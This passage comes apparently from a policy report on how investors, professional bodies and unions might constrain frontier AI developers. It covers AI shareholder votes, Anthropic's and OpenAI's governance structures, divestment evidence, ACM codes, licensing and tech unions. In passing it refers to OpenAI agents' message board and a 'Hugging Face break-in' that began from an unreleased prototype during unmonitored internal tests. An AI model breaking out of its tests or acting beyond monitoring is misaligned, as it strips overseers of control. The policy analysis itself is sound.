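| Amazon | Create an AI advisory council for workers | 0.001% |

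Average support for AI proposals at the three companies was 21.4 per cent in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Across all American companies, the number of AI proposals rose from 12 to 20 over the same period. None had won a majority by June 2026, and median support was about 10 per cent.

The low votes contrast with what investors have said elsewhere. By February 2024, investors managing more than $8.5 trillion had joined a coalition for ethical AI, according to Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*. Joining a coalition carries little risk for an investor, whereas voting against the board may sour its relations with management. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks the votes are low because investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless somebody has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution.

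The proposals also had little to do with catastrophe. None of the ten at Alphabet addressed how the company contains its agents or monitors its internal tests. The closest was the one about the audit committee, which Alphabet opposed partly on the grounds that the company had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. That committee met once in 2025.

American companies have also found it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. A company that wanted to exclude one used to ask SEC staff whether it had legal grounds. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging nearly all of these requests. Companies still have to notify the SEC and the shareholder who made the proposal, and the shareholder can sue.

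This seems to have made a difference at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals, and SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five. Shareholders withdrew three of the others and voted on the remaining four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. However, Zepralka and colleagues found no sign that companies in general had excluded many more proposals than before. Fear of lawsuits made some companies cautious. But shareholders also submitted fewer proposals, about 789, down from 951 the year before.

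The rules may become stricter still. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to reconsider its rules on firms like Glass Lewis, whose recommendations many investors follow. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has suggested that advisory proposals may be improper under state law. In June 2026 SEC staff were preparing to amend the rule that gives shareholders access to the ballot.

### Alphabet's ten-vote shares

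Alphabet has three classes of shares: Class A with one vote each, Class B with ten, and Class C with none. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* cites the company's SEC filings for these figures.

| Class | Shares | Votes | Share of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,824 million | 5,824 million | 41.1% |
| B | 836 million | 8,358 million | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456 million | 0 | 0% |

Class B shares make up less than 7 per cent of Alphabet's shares. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares, which gives them 52.7 per cent of all votes. If every Class A holder supported a resolution and every Class B holder opposed it, the resolution would fail with 41.1 per cent of the vote.

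In 2026 Alphabet's shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on a proposal to give every share one vote, and 3,847 million of these, or 31.1 per cent, were in favour. Alphabet doesn't publish the results by share class. If all 8,358 million Class B votes were cast against the proposal, outside shareholders cast the other 4,012 million, and about 96 per cent of those were in favour. The true figure is lower if any Class B holders supported the proposal or didn't vote.

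The same calculation gives a maximum of 37.6 per cent for the proposal on training data and 11.5 per cent for the one on the audit committee. So the founders' extra votes decided the vote on Alphabet's share structure, but not the votes on AI. Amazon's results support this, because its shares carry one vote each and its shareholders still rejected every AI proposal.

The extra votes may still affect which AI proposals can come to a vote again. Under the SEC's rules, a company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it won less than 15 per cent the second time. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the training data proposal will be eligible again in 2027. But the proposal won about 12 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, so Alphabet could apparently exclude it. It would have qualified easily with 37.6 per cent.

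### Anthropic after its listing

On 20 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its sale of shares to the public at $83 each. These Class A shares have one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many exist. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which has the other 50.1 per cent and no claim on profits.

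Shareholders decide resolutions and fill three of Anthropic's seven board seats by general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, chooses the other four directors, though one of those choices needs additional approval. The trustees also choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty.

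This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want quicker profits. Suppose the company delays a dangerous model and its share price falls by a third. A hedge fund could buy shares cheaply and campaign for directors who would release the model, but it could not win a board seat without the support of the founders or the trust.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show why this matters. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to refuse such an offer. They also have wide freedom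 to decide what counts as benefiting humanity.

Public shareholders have almost no influence over Anthropic, whose filing warns that they "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a general vote. The main exception is when the founders deadlock, in which case the Class F share follows the public vote. The founders lose that share once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Directors' terms would then be staggered over three years, which would still slow any attempt to replace them.

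Outside investors in Anthropic had slightly more power before its listing, when holders of preferred shares elected one of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of the company in shares with no general vote, but they can still bargain as suppliers of computing power.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains why shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust's founding agreement in court. An investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Even if only half of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares counted, the group would need about 850 million, which would have cost $70 billion at the offer price. Delaware law also lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so a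 patient who was harmed by an AI failure but owned no shares could not sue on those grounds.

The trust may also be weaker than its four seats suggest. It has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to proceed. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers.

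Sharma suggests asking a developer's finance chief to estimate what a 90-day delay would cost before the company approves a launch. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, nobody is likely to order it, even if the company's rules allow it. Larkfield could ask Anthropic for this estimate without winning a vote.

Arrangements that keep founders in control of a company are a problem for safety-minded investors because they block good shareholder demands as well as bad ones. The public benefits from these arrangements if the founders care more about safety than the average shareholder does. But if competition gradually makes the founders less careful, no shareholder can force them to change course.

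### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a single body, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director and owns 26 per cent of the business. The foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. In ordinary cases, though, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough.

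In October 2025, California's attorney general secured the committee's power in writing as a condition of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's investors had far more money at stake, but SoftBank's condition was about the restructuring itself.

The foundation is less independent of the business than Anthropic's trust is. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and its 26 per cent stake gains value as OpenAI grows. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, off the company's board.

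A formal right to intervene also does little if nobody can use it safely. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reversed the decision within days under pressure from staff and investors. A power to stop releases also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began with an unreleased prototype. The committee could have ordered better monitoring of internal tests, but only if somebody had told it that the monitoring was missing.

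### What selling achieves

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known attempt to change behaviour by selling shares. In the 1980s American universities and pension funds sold their stakes in companies that did business in South Africa, and many companies left the country. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the campaign had hardly any effect on share prices, either of the companies or in the South African market.

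Their study measured prices, so it can't rule out that the campaign helped to isolate South Africa politically. It also provides little evidence about withholding credit, which seems to have hurt much more. In 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and within weeks the government had suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The banks were mainly worried about getting their money back, but South Africa needed the loans and could not replace them quickly.

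Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen explain why selling shares does so little in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). If some investors refuse to own a company, the rest have to own more of it than they would like, so they demand a higher return. The increase is small because most investors see the company's shares as a fair substitute for other shares. In a simple version of their model, if the company's shares are about as volatile as the rest of the market, the increase is

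Δ = m × w × (1 − ρ²) × φ / (1 − φ)

where m is the extra yearly return that investors demand for the risk of owning shares, w is the company's share of the market, ρ is the correlation between its returns and other companies', and φ is the fraction of investors' money that avoids it. Take a large AI company with 5 per cent of the market and a correlation of 0.7, and let m be 6 percentage points. If a fifth of all money avoids the company, its cost of capital rises by about 0.04 percentage points. Raising $10 billion would then cost it an extra $4 million a year. Even if half of all money stayed away, the extra cost would be about $15 million, far too little to persuade it to buy a $150 million safeguard.

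Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80 per cent of all investable wealth to change the cost of capital by one percentage point. They recommend buying shares and voting them, but ethical investors can't win those votes at Alphabet or Anthropic.

The model assumes a large market in which someone will always buy. A private developer that needs $10 billion this month may have only a dozen possible investors, and losing three of them could delay its next AI model. Selling shares could also hurt a developer that pays its researchers partly in stock, because a lower share price makes rivals' job offers more attractive. But these effects depend on many investors acting together, and another investor might simply buy shares sold at a small discount.

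### What talking and voting achieve

The evidence for private talks is more encouraging. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to change American companies' environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. About 18 per cent succeeded. Successful attempts usually took more than one contact, and companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect. In the year after the first contact, companies that agreed saw their share prices rise about 7 per cent more than expected, while share prices at the others moved about as expected.

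The asset manager decided what counted as success, and it probably approached companies it thought would listen. The rise in share prices suggests that companies agreed to changes that were good for business, or that investors at least thought were. A developer asked to delay a profitable model to protect strangers would not have that reason to agree, so the findings may not apply to AI safety.

An investor can also win a public contest for board seats. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated four directors and won three of the twelve seats. It argued that the oil company had wasted money on poor projects and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. ExxonMobil had lost more than $22 billion in 2020, so large investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard had financial reasons to support the challengers. The campaign also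 depended on ExxonMobil having only one class of voting shares.

ExxonMobil's later conduct is harder to interpret. In January 2022 it announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which left out the much larger emissions from burning the fuel it sold. In October 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Three months later it sued two investors to keep an emissions proposal off its ballot, and they withdrew the proposal.

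The new directors do not seem to have made ExxonMobil behave very differently from Chevron, its closest American rival. Nobody replaced Chevron's directors, yet it announced a similar target for its oil and gas production in October 2021 and agreed to buy the oil company Hess two years later. Both companies went on investing heavily in oil. The comparison is imperfect because Chevron's shareholders had also voted in 2021 for a proposal to cut emissions, so pressure from investors may have influenced the targets at both companies.

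### Owning the whole market

Large pension funds and index funds own shares in nearly every listed company. Some scholars call them universal owners, and argue that they should restrain a company that makes money by endangering the others. A universal owner would lose far more from an AI disaster that shut down banks and power grids than it could lose on one developer's shares.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because these funds also gain from the AI boom. Suppose the stock market is worth $80 trillion, including $20 trillion of AI companies. Faster development would add $2 trillion to the value of AI companies and $600 billion to the rest, but it would also raise the chance of a disaster that halved the value of every company. A fund that owned only AI shares would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of the disaster, because it would weigh a $2 trillion gain against a $10 trillion loss.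 A universal owner, which holds the whole market, would weigh a $2.6 trillion gain against a $40 trillion loss and accept up to a 6.5 per cent chance.

In this example, a universal owner is therefore about three times as cautious as an AI investor, but most people would find a 6.5 per cent chance of such a disaster intolerable. Portfolio losses also exclude the harm the disaster would do to people.

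Universal owners have a clearer reason to oppose racing between developers. If one developer skips safety tests to take $500 billion of business from another, a fund that owns both in equal proportion gains nothing and bears the extra risk. Larkfield should object to that even if it welcomes AI progress in general. But Larkfield can't own a private developer through an index fund, and a private developer might be the one skipping tests.

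The managers of these funds don't have much reason to act on the argument. An index fund that charges 0.05 per cent a year earns $500,000 for each extra $1 billion of its clients' wealth, so it is unlikely to hire a team of AI specialists to protect that sum. Its rivals' clients would also benefit from the team's work without paying for it. If a manager who picks shares avoids AI during a boom, the fund looks bad next to its competitors. The votes at Amazon, where no founder could block the outcome, suggest that universal owners aren't trying very hard.

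If they did try, they could be sued under competition law. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had used their stakes in rival coal companies to reduce coal output. Funds that pressed every AI developer to slow down together could face a similar claim. Larkfield's request is easier to defend, because each developer could monitor its internal tests without selling less.

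## Setting and enforcing duties for AI professionals

A profession can influence the engineers inside a company, including those who work on models that customers never see, whereas shareholders press the company from outside. It can write a code of conduct, control who enters the field, discipline members who break the code, and protect members who refuse orders that conflict with the code.

Anyone can write a code of ethics, but the other three powers depend on a licence or certificate that employers require. A surgeon who loses her licence can't simply move to another hospital, so she has a strong reason to follow the rules. A hospital that dismisses her for following them has to replace her with a surgeon who must follow the same rules. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so if an engineer at Ferrin, the invented developer, refuses to run an unmonitored test, Ferrin can give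 the job to someone who isn't bound by a code of ethics.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, is the closest thing these engineers have to a professional body. Under its 2018 code, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning and report signs of danger, even if that means going over their managers' heads. Any ACM member who saw the OpenAI agents' message board in May 2026 would have had a duty to report it.

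Under procedures published by 2022, ACM can ban a member from its conferences and journals or expel them. It also treats retaliation against someone who complains in good faith as a breach of the code. But it has no power over a member's employer, and an expelled engineer can keep working. In early 2023 its magazine, Communications of the ACM, reported that ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate.

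### Whether reading a code changes decisions

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

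Everyone then considered 11 situations, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and either chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an emissions test.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the 11 situations, among students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

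This evidence against codes is weaker than it looks. With groups of 49 and 56, the study could reliably detect a difference in any one situation only if it was about 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Both groups also believed that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM's text with a general appeal to good conduct. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, with nobody's job at risk, so the experiment can't show whether a code helps an engineer who already wants to refuse, or whether people would obey one if breaking it could end their careers. Several earlier studies of codes in business found fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

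The students' answers on Volkswagen suggest another approach, which is to teach ethics through well-known disasters. None of the 19 who mentioned the real scandal would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. Students may learn more from such cases than from a list of principles, though those who follow such news may also care more about ethics to begin with.

### Duties on users and duties on builders

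Most of the professional rules about AI from 2025 and 2026 apply to people who use it. AAPOR (2026), the American association of survey researchers, proposed new duties of disclosure and responsibility, partly because its members increasingly work with AI. In April, ICE (2026), the British institution of civil engineers, published a new code that also responds to the rise of AI.

Lawyers who rely on a chatbot's inventions can lose the right to practise, but their regulators have no power over the company that built the chatbot. In June 2025 the High Court in London heard two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist, and it referred lawyers to their regulators. Similarly, the American Medical Association called that month for clinical AI tools to be explainable and for someone other than the developer to judge whether they were, but it can't discipline a developer that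 ignores this.

Professional bodies closer to the people who build AI have mostly offered advice and training. In 2026, ACM's technology policy council published a brief on AI agents. It found that neither American policy nor new guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies fully settles who is accountable for the agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. The brief is policy advice and doesn't bind ACM's members. The engineering society IEEE, which also writes technical standards, held its first Ethics Week in September 2026. Its code of ethics forbids members to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation (IEEE, 2020), but it doesn't bind companies that develop AI, because they aren't members.

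Cybersecurity comes closer to having a credential that specialists need for work. ISC2, which certifies security specialists, has launched a code of conduct that covers AI, with input from nearly 1,400 professionals, according to DigiWorld's *ISC2 launch a global code of conduct for cybersecurity professionals*. Many employers ask for an ISC2 certificate, so a specialist who lost one would find some jobs harder to get. However, most people who train AI models don't need one.

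### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to laboratory staff, so he put off the next step in his experiment.

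In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause such experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that the work could resume under strict rules.

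The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

Biologists had no licence that could be revoked, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money. Commercial pressure was also still weak. Stanford was already seeking a patent, but Genentech, the first company built on the technique, did not start until 1976. Frontier AI developers raise their own money and lose sales if they stop, so an AI researcher who called for a pause would have no funder like the NIH to enforce it.

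Congress passed no law on the subject, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance in 1977. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. Researchers lost months of work to the pause, which probably prevented little harm. They could not have known that in 1974, and relaxing the rules later was much easier than recalling an escaped organism would have been.

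### Anaesthesiologists and executions

American states usually execute prisoners by lethal injection, and some have asked anaesthesiologists to help. The American Medical Association had opposed doctors' involvement in executions for decades, but a doctor who ignored it risked little. In February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies these specialists, adopted the association's position as its own rule and gave itself the power to revoke the certificates of anaesthesiologists who took part in executions. The board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) explains that the board takes no position on the death penalty itself.

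The board is private, and its certificate is not a licence to practise medicine. But an anaesthesiologist who lost the certificate would be unable to work in most hospitals, according to KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections*. A private credential can therefore work much like a licence if enough employers require it.

A private body may have more freedom than a public one. North Carolina's medical board, a public body that licenses doctors, threatened in 2007 to discipline doctors who took part in executions. The state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board could not do so, because state law required a doctor to be present at executions.

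Critics thought the anaesthesiologists' rule was too harsh. The president of the Missouri Society of Anesthesiologists agreed that members should stay away from executions but objected to punishing them for a legal act, according to Missourinet's *MO anesthesiologist calls national board's ban on lethal injection vindictive* (2010). Ethicists writing in the *Hastings Center Report* accepted that a medical society could expel members who took part, but argued that a certifying body should not revoke their certification, according to Medical Xpress' *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned, ethicists argue* (2011). A rule against lawful but reckless AI work would meet the same objection.

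It is hard to tell how much the rule has affected executions, because a prison can use another kind of doctor or a technician. In an earlier case, refusal stopped an execution because a judge had required a medical professional to take part. In February 2006 the federal judge let California use its normal drugs on a prisoner only if somebody qualified made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to do this, then withdrew on ethical grounds hours before the execution. The state could not find willing replacements and called it off.

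### Psychologists and interrogations

The American Psychological Association also had a code and a system of discipline, but used them very differently. In 2005, amid reports that American interrogators were abusing prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere, it set up a task force to consider whether psychologists could take part in interrogations. The task force said they could, and the association's board adopted the task force's guidelines within a week.

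Ten years later the association published an investigation by outside lawyers, the *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015), usually called the Hoffman report. The lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents, interviewed 148 people, and concluded that the association's ethics director and other officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines no stricter than the department's own. A draft would have restricted psychologists' involvement in techniques that deliberately caused psychological distress, but a military member of the task force wrote a replacement without that restriction.

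The lawyers found that the association's officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided looking into it, but did not find that the officials knew of the government's "enhanced interrogation" programme. They also found that the association had mishandled ethics complaints to protect prominent national security psychologists.

According to the report, the main motive was to win favour with the department, one of the largest employers of psychologists. About 7 per cent of the association's members worked with or for the department, according to PsychiatryOnline. The psychiatrists' association took a stricter line, and the Pentagon responded in 2006 by saying it would prefer to use psychologists.

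Some people named in the report reject it. Four said it left out restrictive military guidelines then in force, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*. Three retired military psychologists sued the association and the law firm for defamation. In November 2025 a Washington, D.C., appeals court upheld the law under which the defendants want the case dismissed, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act*, but it did not rule on whether the report was accurate. Since 2015 the association has barred its members from national security interrogations.

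A professional body for AI engineers would be even more exposed to this kind of influence, because a few AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to write its rules.

### The licence that software engineers did not want

In the United States, engineers who offer their services to the public generally need a state licence. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. From 2007, its licensing board worked with several engineering societies to promote such licensing elsewhere, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE 2018).

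The national examining body, NCEES, introduced a software exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In one set of NCEES results, 16 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 1,608 for electrical power. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and it dropped the software exam after April 2019.

Candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and IEEE-USA InSight pointed out that many competent programmers had the wrong background for it. But even an easier route would probably have attracted few people, because hardly anyone needed the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so a programmer at a software company could do the same job without a licence. ACM had also declined to support licensing in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not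 make software more reliable.

### What a licence for AI engineers would require

An AI licence would need a clear list of tasks that only its holders could approve, or it would attract as few candidates as the software exam did. The list could be short, perhaps covering the largest training runs and security tests of AI agents. Somebody would also have to write an exam, investigate complaints and require a licensed engineer's signature. A legislature could require the signature, but so could insurers or large customers, much as hospitals require anaesthesiologists to be certified.

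Building such a system is slow. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that the software exam needed letters of support from ten state boards and a study of what software engineers do, and that NCEES expected the study and remaining work to take up to three years. At that pace, an AI exam approved today would open around the end of 2029. ENR's *Civil engineer license exam update focuses on specializations* reports that NCEES generally updates its civil engineering exams only every five to seven years. An exam on keeping records, containing tests of AI systems and knowing when to stop them would stay current longer than one on particular models, which would be out of date before anyone took it.

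The best argument for a licence is that it would make a willing replacement harder to find. Suppose 200 engineers are qualified to approve Ferrin's security tests, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to approve a test without monitoring. Ferrin needs only one willing engineer, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If the threat of losing a licence cuts each engineer's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 18 per cent. But if the licensing board protected prominent members, as the psychologists' association did according to the Hoffman report, the threat wouldn't be credible and the overall chance would stay close to 98 per cent.

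The objections to licensing are strong when it would cover everyone who builds AI, but weaker when it would only require a few people to sign for precautions that an inspector can check. Opponents can argue that nobody yet knows enough about making frontier models safe to set an exam on it. A 2015 White House review of licensing across many occupations found that it often raised prices, and that most research did not show it improved quality or safety. A licence could also shut out talented people without formal training, or push developers to do the work abroad.

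A signature could also let executives shift the blame and punishment for their own choices onto an engineer who signed under pressure. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at Volkswagen told managers they objected to the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. A licence could have required them to report it and given them a reason to fear staying silent, provided that someone outside the company could find out what they had known.

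## Bargaining and refusing as AI workers

A company can replace one engineer who refuses an order much more easily than two hundred who refuse on the same day. Volkswagen's engineers might have stopped the cheating software if they had all refused to write it instead of only complaining. Workers can refuse together through a union or by agreeing among themselves, without a licence or a professional body.

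Actors, writers and dockworkers can bargain over how their employers use AI, because many already belong to strong unions. But they have no say in how a developer trains or tests a model. The researchers and engineers who build AI could influence that, because developers badly need their skills, but few belong to a union. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, cites official figures that 3.7 per cent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs are union members, compared with 10 per cent in other industries.

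### How Hollywood's unions bargained over AI

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, and not train AI on its members' work. The studios instead offered a yearly meeting about new technology. The writers went on strike on 2 May for 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November, partly over digital replicas, which are AI copies of an actor's face or voice.

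The writers won much of what they wanted on scripts. Studios promised to disclose when material given to writers comes from AI, and not to force writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The writers did not win a ban on training, but the guild kept the ability to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI (DLA Piper, 2023).

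The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, added little to this. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it can't veto the deal.

The actors' 2026 negotiations were mostly about synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look like real people but don't copy anyone in particular. The union was expected to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the union what a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a nonstarter because studios had not yet used such performers. The two sides instead agreed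 that studios would not use a synthetic performer in a role a human could play unless it brought "significant additional value". More than 91 per cent of the members who voted approved the contract.

A producer who wants a synthetic performer to play a shopkeeper has to notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer adds more than a digital replica of a real actor would. This is hard to show because the two technologies can do nearly the same things. To use a replica, however, the producer needs the actor's consent and has to pay the actor. If the talks fail, the union can take the case to an arbitrator. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) notes that damages can exceed what the human actor would have earned. Otherwise, a producer who broke the rule would risk paying only the wage it had tried to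 save.

The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay will deter producers. But a producer who starts early enough will lose little time. The contract also doesn't define "significant additional value", so its strength will depend on how the first few arbitrators interpret that phrase.

Another clause bars producers from using an actor's digital replica during a strike for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do. Without it, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors.

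All these terms limit how studios use AI at work, but none limits catastrophic risk. A studio could obey every clause while renting its AI from a developer that runs unmonitored agents. The clauses on training data come closest to affecting developers, but they cover notice and payment, not how anyone tests a model.

### The dockworkers' automation terms

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days and closed ports from Maine to Texas. Its members returned to work after employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and the two sides then negotiated over automation. The deal they reached in January 2025 keeps an existing ban on port equipment "devoid of human interaction" and guarantees staffing for new equipment that is partly automated.

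The dockworkers could win this ban because shipping companies had nowhere else to send most of the cargo. They wanted to keep jobs, but the ban may also have a small safety benefit. A port that still employed crane operators might recover sooner from a cyberattack that disabled its software, provided they could work the cranes by hand. The contract doesn't regulate AI models, so it wouldn't make such an attack less likely.

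### Google's weapons pledge

The best-known victory by people who build AI came in 2018, when Google employees protested against the company's contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

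Amazon and Microsoft stayed in that competition, which suggests the protest changed what Google did. It had much less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Project Maven with other contractors.

Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. More than 600 employees, about 0.3 per cent of Google's workforce, signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. Nearly 5 per cent of the workforce had supported the 2018 letter. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power.

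Google also faced competitive pressure, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's managers could see that the same might happen to Google if it refused.

A company can also sign a contract that limits its ability to give in to a protest. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. Employees who want Google to withdraw are therefore asking it to break a contract, whereas in 2018 it only had to let one expire.

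### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer. In a vote of DeepMind employees already in the Communication Workers Union, 98 per cent supported the bid. They asked Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google replied that staff as a whole had not voted. As of 1 December, about 1,200 employees were due to vote soon on whether the union should represent them.

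Management argues that a union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies employees work on. British law partly supports this argument. When a union wins recognition through the legal procedure, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The law also protects strikers only in disputes about matters such as working conditions and the allocation of work, so a strike to cancel a Pentagon contract might be unlawful. A personal right to refuse certain projects looks more like an ordinary condition of employment, and Google could agree to it voluntarily.

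Such a right would protect the person who refuses, but it might not stop the project. If ten people on a team of thirty objected, Google could replace them with ten others who didn't. The right would also have to cover more than military work to affect catastrophic risk in general. It could, for example, let staff refuse to run an unmonitored security test.

British unions have gained easier access to workers. According to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026), a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its offices.

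### The revolt that brought back Sam Altman

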